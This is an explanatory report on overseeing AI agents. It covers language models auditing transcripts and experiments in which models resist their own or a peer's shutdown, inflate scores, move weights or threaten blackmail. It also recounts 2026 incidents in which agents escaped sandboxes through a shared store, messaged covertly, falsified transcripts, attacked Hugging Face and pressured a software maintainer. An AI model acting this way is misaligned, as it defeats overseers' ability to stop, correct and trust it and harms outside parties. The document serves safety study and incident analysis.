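The comparison gives the new method an advantage because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults the records were meant to reveal. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on faults that someone else chose. It flagged none of the 120 harmless runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since a method that wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless runs would still have about a one-in-20 chance of the same result. The method also depends on the harness keeping accurate records, and it does not cover channels that the harness doesn't record.

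### When a language model is the reader

A model that reads a transcript may find the right answer but be unable to identify which parts of the record support it. Dai and colleagues asked models from three vendors to quote the passages behind their answers and to mark which had support beyond the agent's own words. The models marked roughly 87% to 96% of their quotations as having such support, but a mechanical check found it for only 41% to 69%. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations did not appear in the material. Software can check for missing quotations, so a firm should run that check before a person relies on the model's report.

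False alarms also make the models' flags less reliable. The model that caught 49% of the altered copies wrongly flagged 5% of the originals, so if one record in 100 had been altered, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 85% of the altered copies but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct at the same rate of alteration.

The wording of the question also affected what Claude Sonnet 5 caught. Dai and colleagues showed it the 14 records in which the harness aider had invented a sentence. When they asked whether the records were faithful, it flagged all of them. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. Asking directly did not help with omissions, as it called 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

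Long transcripts cause further errors. In the original tests on Who&When, models were best at finding the step when they read the log one step at a time. In Chen and colleagues' tests, they did better when they read everything at once, possibly because the step-by-step inputs eventually grew too long for the model to use well. DeFA divides a long run into segments and gives the model one segment in full with summaries of the others. The segments are easier to read, but a summary may leave out the detail that links two distant steps.

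A model might also be too lenient towards text written by another copy of itself. Dai and colleagues' results show little sign of this, though they did not measure leniency directly. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs in which it had driven the agent, and in 88% of runs driven by GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had driven neither set, showed a similar drop, from 81% to 77%. A model that names a fault could still misjudge how serious it is, however, and in some shutdown experiments models inflated another model's score. Using a reader from a different vendor at least avoids having a model judge its own work.

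Using a different model to read the records may also avoid repeating some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent answered five because it overlooked *Demon Slayer* in a table, a reader that made the same oversight would see nothing wrong. Hidden instructions are a danger even if the models differ, because the transcript contains the same web page or email that misled the agent. Shah and Kathrotia warn that attackers can target a model that checks untrusted text. They recommend having the model only extract facts while a fixed rule makes the decision, and saving the model's input and output so that a person can review them.

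### Finding a problem in time

The evidence is much stronger for reconstructing a failure afterwards than for detecting one in time to act. Attribution benchmarks begin with a run that has already failed, so the software doesn't have to work out whether anything went wrong. It can usually read the whole run and sometimes receives the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the step accuracy of Chen and colleagues' best method fell from 33.3% to 27.6%. A monitor that watches agents at work has neither the answer nor the later steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail without producing an error message, and that the effects of a bad decision may appear only many steps later.

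At the three-agent firm, the records agent sent the whole file at 09:14:12 and the email went out at 09:14:31, so a person would have had 19 seconds to notice. AgentTrace analyses a run in 0.12 seconds, but it works back from a visible error, and the first one here was the email itself. ReCast would not have helped either, because it needs the complete run to score each step. Jin and colleagues mention another system, AgentForesight, that looks for decisive errors in unfinished runs, but they ran their own tests only on finished ones.

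Simple checks at a known boundary are fast enough that software could hold an email until it had checked where the contents came from. Shah and Kathrotia's checks typically took between 12 and 82 millionths of a second. Such checks work for problems that someone has described in advance. To catch other problems, a monitor has to interpret what the agents are doing. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark on which ordinary language models detected at most 49% of violations in coding and terminal work.

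False alarms also do more harm during a run than in an audit afterward. An auditor who reads 699 irrelevant messages loses about six hours, but a monitor that stopped the agents at every flag would interrupt harmless work 699 times, and staff would probably raise its threshold or switch it off. A model's flag is therefore better used to hold a single message or call a person, while a narrow rule with few false alarms can trigger a stop by itself.

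## Experiments on whether AI agents accept shutdown

Flagging a problem with a monitor achieves little if the agents ignore the order to stop. Since 2025, researchers have staged situations where someone is about to shut down the agent being tested or another agent, and counted how often the tested agent interferes. The rates range from zero to almost 100%, sometimes for the same model, so the results depend heavily on the details of each experiment.

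### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test in 2025. An agent had to solve a list of maths problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would trigger a shutdown, which would leave the task unfinished. Palisade counted an agent as resisting if it bypassed the shutdown and answered further problems.

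In the first round, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. Thorstad describes a later round with thirteen models, in which o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the agents to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The table combines Thorstad's figures for Grok 4 with those from News Ghana.

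| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow shutdown, with priority over every other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

A firm would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Palisade saw more resistance from OpenAI's models when it moved the shutdown instruction there, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users'. Palisade could not explain the increase.

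Thorstad gives several reasons not to read too much into these results. The agents had only maths problems to finish, so nothing harmful depended on the shutdown. The results came from a single study of a single task, and one model accounted for most of the resistance. The last point is true only of agents that had been told to comply. Without that instruction, three of the thirteen models resisted almost every time.

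A model that accepts shutdown in one test may not accept it in another. Claude Opus 4 never resisted shutdown in Palisade's first round. In an experiment Anthropic reported, the same model read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. News Ghana reports that the model threatened to reveal the affair in about 84% of runs.

### What clearer instructions changed

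Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the agents in Palisade's test were mostly unsure which instruction took priority. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and the shutdown would prevent that. To check this explanation, the researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
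|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown ordered only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which the model complied immediately. The researchers counted every other response as a failure, including a brief look around or an attempt to hand in answers early, so the remaining 93% were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful resistance. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it always wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress.

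The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most when instructed to comply. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, but some resistance remained. In DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's prompts were less effective than DeepMind's.

If wording explains most of the resistance, these models probably have no strong drive to survive, but staff must also depend on someone having written the right instruction in advance. The DeepMind researchers do not claim that their instructions would work everywhere. They regard the original results as evidence that unclear instructions can lead to accidents, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

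A critic who commented on the post disagreed with this interpretation, arguing that a model might recognise that staying on helps with almost any task, and give way only because an explicit instruction currently outweighs that reasoning. Instructions would then prevent only the forms of resistance that their author had thought of. One of the researchers answered that a general tendency towards self-preservation wasn't needed to explain the results, because shutdown would have prevented the particular task the model had been given. The test can't decide between these views, because both predict that a clear instruction will stop the resistance.

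Even 1,000 runs without a failure leave some uncertainty. If a model refused 0.3% of the time, 1,000 runs would still show no refusal about once in 20 attempts. For 100 agents that each refuse independently at that rate, the chance that all of them stop is

0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so in about a quarter of cases at least one would keep running.

Somewhat newer models have been given different tests. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in only 1% of trials when it had no other agent to consider. That test did not include a half-finished list of problems, so the low rate does not show that newer models would do better in Palisade's test. The rate changed sharply once the model knew of another agent.

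### When another agent is about to be shut down

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues studied agents whose work would lead to another model's shutdown. They use "peer-preservation" for behaviour that protects another model contrary to the user's instructions. Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes the scenarios, which take place at a fictional company. One model evaluates a second model or manages its files, and learns from company documents that doing this job properly will lead to the second model's shutdown. The first model is not instructed to protect the second.

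| The agent's job | Result if it does the job properly | What counts as interference |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a peer's work | The peer scores too low and is shut down | Inflating the score |
| Grade a peer, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Disabling the shutdown |
| Grade a peer, sometimes under observation | The same | Following the rules only when observed |
| Manage files that include the peer's weights | The weights are deleted | Moving the weights elsewhere |

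The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so moving them could allow someone to run the model again later.

All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected peers in some scenarios. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash from Google, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only the record of how the model and its peer had worked together, from cooperative to hostile. Models interfered more often for a cooperative peer, which is good evidence that the history affected their behaviour. They also interfered for peers they recognised as uncooperative.

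Kahn reports the highest rates for Google's models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a friendly peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. These rates are for particular scenarios, so they do not mean that the models protect a peer in nearly every situation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical, and sometimes tried to persuade the user to reconsider. Staff would notice such a refusal at once, whereas they might never discover an inflated score. But if they had relied on the agent to carry out the shutdown, the other model would still be running.

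The presence of a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. In a separate test, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* compared four models' decisions about their own shutdown with and without information about a peer.

| Model | Study | Self-preservation without a peer | With a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Potter and colleagues, as reported by Kahn | 1% | 31% |
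| GPT-4o | Yang | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2% | 83% |

The two studies used different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable, but both found the increase. Yang also found a pattern of full compliance among the four models, so the increase was not universal. A firm that finds its mail agent accepts shutdown when tested alone has therefore not shown that the agent will accept it while working with the planner and the records agent.

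### What a replication confirmed

Other researchers later repeated part of Potter and colleagues' study with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In most scenarios, the models again protected peers more when those peers had a better history. The new rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

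The paper gives the number of runs for each combination of model, scenario and history as 50 in one place and 100 in another. For a measured rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 runs and 10 with 100, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Part of the difference may come from changes to the models. Potter's team also got results that differed from the published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the original software and settings. Google may have changed the model or the service that runs it. A shutdown test can therefore go out of date even if the firm renting the model changes nothing.

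The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of interference did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. This makes special loyalty to other AI systems a less likely explanation. The models may instead have been reacting to any colleague facing a serious loss.

Larger models did not interfere more. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest models generally protected peers most, though the rate did not fall steadily with size. Longer reasoning raised the rate in Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. These results give little basis for predicting what a new model will do.

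Misunderstanding does not seem to explain all of the behaviour either. In 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 interfered, its written reasoning contained an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead. A language model classified the runs, and written reasoning does not always reliably show what caused a model's actions. Even so, this pattern differs from the confusion about priorities that the DeepMind researchers found in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

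### Agents with no task to finish

Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff removed more of the conflict between a task and a shutdown. Their study of 23 September 2026, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, covered 17 models, according to Financial Express. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs and 8.4% of control runs.

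etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the researchers only asked the agents to explore their environment, so they had no work that a shutdown would interrupt. An unfinished task is the main explanation for the results of Palisade's test, but it can't explain this interference.

Neither etailment nor Financial Express describes the control runs, which makes the gap between 38.3% and 8.4% hard to interpret. If the controls differed only in having no other agents, the gap would measure the effect of other agents being present. If they also involved a different kind of shutdown or a different reason to touch the mechanism, the gap would combine several effects. The average across 17 models could also hide large differences between them, since a few models that nearly always interfere can produce the same average as many that sometimes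 do.

The researchers also varied the situation, and etailment gives the direction of each effect.

| Change to the situation | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| More agents | More |
| A shutdown that seems more final | More |
| An explicit ban on interfering | Less, but not zero |
| An unfamiliar agent as the target | Less |
| Shutdown presented as routine | Much less |
| A task unrelated to the shutdown | Almost none |
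| A task that itself triggers the shutdown | More again |

The effect of giving agents an unrelated task is reassuring for ordinary work. Agents with nothing to do but explore may have focused on the shutdown because it was the most notable thing they found. At the three-agent firm, a records agent busy looking up delivery dates would probably pay little attention to the mail agent's shutdown.

The last row is more worrying. If staff ask the planner to stop the mail agent, the shutdown is the planner's task, and interference increased again in that condition. Familiarity made interference more likely in this study, as did a good working history in Potter and colleagues' experiments, yet a manager might choose the planner because it knows the mail agent's work best.

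### Stopping an agent with text it reads

Someone who doesn't control an agent can sometimes still send it a message, as when a website's owner adds text telling visiting agents to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduced a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test this, and later versions include newer models. An agent receives a harmful task, such as collecting personal details from a website, and the stop text appears on the second page it visits. Nothing enforces the stop, so it works only if the agent complies.

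The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios. The researchers tested four kinds of stop text: a direct order, a legal warning, a string of characters chosen by an optimisation program, and AutoGuard, a text that another program selected after many trials. AutoGuard is meant to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate.

Some agents refuse the harmful task before they see any stop text. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues divide the share of runs that stop at the text by the share that get that far. If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the outset and 45 stop when they read the text, the rate is

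45 ÷ (100 − 40) = 75%

Averaged across models and types of agent, AutoGuard stopped 47.1% of the runs that reached it, the direct order 46.3%, the legal warning 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. Averaged across all four texts, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46.2% of the runs that reached one, while Gemma 4 stopped in 8.9%. The highest stop rate was 98.1%, for AutoGuard on an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could process images.

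Agents told to ignore stop messages were much harder to halt. AutoGuard stopped 16.4% of those runs, and the direct order stopped 7.7%. A person who misuses an agent can add such instructions in advance, so stop messages are least reliable against someone who expects them.

The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong, which the researchers tested by placing the texts in 250 legitimate tasks carried out by GPT-5.2. The table's middle column is a share of all harmful runs with that model, including runs in which the model refused before reaching the text.

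| Text on the page | Harmful runs that stopped at the text | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Direct order | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |

The direct order halted about half of the harmful runs and nearly all the legitimate work. AutoGuard was more selective, but it still cut the number of tasks legitimate agents completed by more than two-thirds. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting such text to pages where an agent could do serious damage, like payment or account settings pages.

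A website owner should also expect lower rates than these, because the researchers made sure that every agent that got far enough saw the text. A real agent may never open the page, or its harness may remove the text before the model reads it. If only half the agents saw AutoGuard, the average rate of 47.1% would fall to about 24%. The researchers ran each combination once, so small differences between methods or models may be due to chance.

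Stop messages on web pages could become less effective as security improves, because an agent trained to resist prompt injection may also ignore them. An agent that follows a helpful stop message from an unknown website may also follow a harmful message. Lee and colleagues propose an authenticated channel through which a site could give agents binding limits, but the agent or its software would still have to honour them. They also note that a model's provider can reliably halt an agent from the server side, which a website owner cannot do.

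### What causes the interference, and how common it might be

The experiments do not establish why models interfere. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team did not know the mechanism. The paper's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve models. Models treated human colleagues similarly, which fits an overly broad idea of harm better than a bond between AI systems. They interfered less when shutdown seemed routine, which suggests that they also respond to how a story presents the event.

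None of these results demonstrates a survival drive. In Palisade's test, resisting shutdown could help the model finish its task, and in the peer experiments, resistance usually protected a different model. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs where it faced replacement, which counts against a strong drive but doesn't rule out a weak one that a clear instruction can override. To detect a weak drive, researchers would need a test in which the instructions were clear, the model believed the threat, and surviving didn't help it complete any task.

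It is hard to design a shutdown test that a model will treat as real. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. In the smaller group of failures that occurred after an advance instruction to allow shutdown, the share was 89%. A model that treats the notice as a puzzle might interfere with shutdown as the apparent solution, while one that treats it as a safety test might behave better than usual, so the results could be biased in either direction.

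The choice of prompts may also raise the rates. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found in research published in March 2026 that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage for self-preservation came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of a goal. Without that language, which companies rarely use, the risk fell to almost nothing. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. Her team also repeated the file scenario with two agent harnesses that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently moved the peer's weights. Those runs used real software, but the company and the threatened peer were still fictional.

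Estimating how often deployed agents interfere with stop orders also requires knowing what share of real stop orders resemble these situations. Suppose that agents interfere 38.3% of the time in such situations and never otherwise. They would then interfere with 3.8% of all stop orders if one in ten were of this kind, and with about 0.004% if one in 10,000 were. No experiment here measures that share. It also can't be determined from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents cooperated without authorisation.

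Even without an exact rate of interference, these experiments give a firm enough reason not to make the planner responsible for shutting down the mail agent. Some capable models interfered often, under conditions that would be hard to rule out in advance, and an explicit ban did not always prevent it. However, the researchers left the means of interference within the agent's reach, so the rates do not show that an agent could defeat a control it cannot access. Such an agent could still try to talk the user out of the shutdown, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

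## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed about records and stopping

In the largest agent incident of 2026, some 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days in July. Neither of the two main investigations describes an order to stop the agents during the attack, although staff had seen warning signs since May. The agents did not have to disable a shutdown control or talk anyone out of using one, so the incident tested the people and records around them more than their willingness to shut down.

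The main evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers its own systems and response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), prepared with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, covers what the agents did and why.

### How isolated agents found one another

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards its products use to block dangerous requests. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6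 Sol.

The agents sometimes needed to install software, so their sandboxes could all reach one internal package store, which ran on Artifactory. The store did not isolate its users from one another. Agents noticed signs of one another's activity there and began to leave messages, which made the store a covert channel.

Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for ways to cheat, and while looking they found other agents with the same problem.

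METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents assigned one another work, set up personal mailboxes and passed on their notes before their runs ended. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring software worked so they could get a pass on tasks they couldn't solve. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

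Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR also searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a person what was happening. It found between three and six, and none of them told a person. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, while others saw nobody they could report to. A firm should not expect one agent to report another, especially if it has given the agents no way to do so.

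### The chances to act

The table follows OpenAI's account, with details from METR. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
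| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy traffic made the store unavailable | Staff found the compromise, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | New runs began | Staff brought a rebuilt store online and resumed the evaluations |
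| 8 July | They set up new message boards and reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no response |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI reports no new activity | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | They took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
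| 20 July | OpenAI's containment cut off their remaining routes | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is a weaker claim than the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, because an earlier response would have prevented the breach only if it had also changed what happened when the agents ran again.

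### Where the response failed

The missed chances had different causes, which need different fixes. Until 19 July, the main difficulty was seeing the agents' messages. No message triggered any of the alerts that OpenAI describes. A scan of the internal network triggered the alert on 27 June, trouble with the store triggered the one on 5 July, and unusual requests linked to the store's accounts triggered the one on 19 July. OpenAI reports no alert in the eleven days between the first message on the new boards and the 19 July alert.

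On 27 June, however, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. When OpenAI dealt with the compromised store on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or how much the messages mattered. Staff repaired the store as they would after any break-in, by removing a shared credential and blocking the vulnerable functions. In a later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later saw it as a case of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

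The advice of 27 June was a failure to decide, since the staff who gave it had both an alert and a correct explanation. Neither report gives their reasons. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises OpenAI for leaving out its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that hostile activity from an ExploitGym run may have looked normal, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack.

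The decision to resume on 7 July mattered at least as much. OpenAI had closed the old route, but it was still using a model that had trained while the first message board existed. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 that day, and an agent had left the first message on a new board by 16:01 the next day, 19 hours later. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June and restarted it with the same model and a similar store, the agents might well have started a new board two weeks earlier.

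Stopping everything was also slow once staff had decided to do it. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to end the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July.

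Agents can leave behind data that outlasts them. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different unreleased model. They found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. At the three-agent firm, replacing the mail agent would do little good if its successor read the same notes in the shared folder.

Hugging Face's response shows the value of an enforced stop. When the company revoked the stolen credentials, agents that still wanted access could not get it. Some decided to wait, and at least one posted on the board that a token no longer worked. But the attack had already slowed, because a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. They included all eleven that METR's software had classed as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but couldn't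 identify it, so the slowdown is not evidence for any deliberate control.

The agents had stop signals of their own, including HOLD, VETO and STOP, but these were only requests. In one case, an agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea, and the first obeyed. In another, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead.

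### Why investigators could still reconstruct the attack

METR had two main records that it could check against each other: a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It estimates from this that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts also let METR connect the names on the board to particular agents, which matters because any agent could post under any name, and one impersonated another by accident.

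Records from the two companies showed that their incidents were connected. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. An agent that falsified OpenAI's records would not have changed Hugging Face's records.

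Agents falsified some records. They believed that scoring software would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, although OpenAI ran no such check. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which a recorded command or result differed from what had happened. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case METR already knew about. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests.

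The agents had much less success altering existing entries. Many edited or deleted log files inside their sandboxes, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a separate mechanism, so these edits did not change what METR read. METR found no case of an agent rewriting its earlier history in the transcripts. The transcripts also showed how agents had prepared their false entries, which helped investigators recognise those entries as false.

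OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means only that nobody altered the log after software wrote it, or if its monitors use a different record. An auditor needs to know which explanation is right, because a tamper-evident log reveals only changes made after an entry is written.

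The good outcome also depended on the agents' aim, which was to fool an automatic scorer. They only rarely wrote about hiding from people. METR saw no sign that they tried to disguise their written reasoning, which became one of its best sources. Agents that set out to mislead human investigators might have left a much poorer record.

### Gaps in the reconstruction

Some evidence was missing. Parts of the transcripts disappeared when sandboxes reset, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July did not include files that agents had exchanged through outside services. Agents had gained wide control over the machines running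 the store a day before the copy was made. METR considers it unlikely that they had altered the board significantly but can't rule it out.

The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. METR did not examine the messages from May, the events of 19 July, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. Most of what is known about OpenAI's missed chances therefore comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from the removals it marks, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions.

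The amount of material created another weakness. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices, and most transcripts were far too long to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious change that an attacking agent had submitted under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that the label was deceptive.

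GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR was asking the model to judge its own copies' conduct. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The figure of 1,200 agents is still fairly reliable because a simple text search produced most of the transcripts behind it. The findings about the agents' motives are less certain because they depend on how the model interpreted long and often cryptic texts.

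### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, and trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. It believes that the models generalised from this training to improvised channels, which sometimes helped them earn a reward. OpenAI found that, in one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level. Serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent was not supposed to pass on, rose sharply, which a count of unauthorised messages would have missed.

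In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, is more worried about the channels themselves. He expects more capable agents to create their own means of communication more often, and thinks this could make it easier for them to develop goals that nobody intended. A firm can act on both views by letting agents talk through a channel that it records and treating any other exchange as a reason to investigate.

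OpenAI's second lesson is that safeguards for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should overlap and be independent of one another. The package store supplied software to every sandbox. Once agents found how to misuse it, they could contact one another and reach the internet through it, so both kinds of isolation failed. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards. OpenAI has since removed the store from that research environment and is adding separate network barriers around each sandbox and around the larger cluster of machines.

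The company now also expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody made a case for stopping it.

To check whether better monitoring would have helped, OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning and actions. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's list of events dates the first outside connection to just after midnight on 8 July, over three days before the breach, so the 30 minutes were probably measured from a later step. The people who built the system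 also knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

A case in September is better evidence because nobody knew the outcome in advance. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

### A quicker stop in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public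 software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI also had trouble seeing what its agents were doing, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and AISI learned of the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then responded much faster than OpenAI had. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

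Scale explains part of the difference, since AISI had 122 runs to deal with and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's agents also had permission to use the internet and did not try to break out of their sandboxes, so the controls that staff used to stop them were intact. Even so, AISI stopped all the related runs before it knew which had gone wrong, and OpenAI's on-call staff could have done the same on 27 June.

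The AISI agents were supposed to work separately, but one left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Separate sandboxes did not keep the runs apart, because every agent could read the same public website. When people publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent responsible edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An investigator who relied only on the public pages could have been misled.

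### Messages on a dormant wiki

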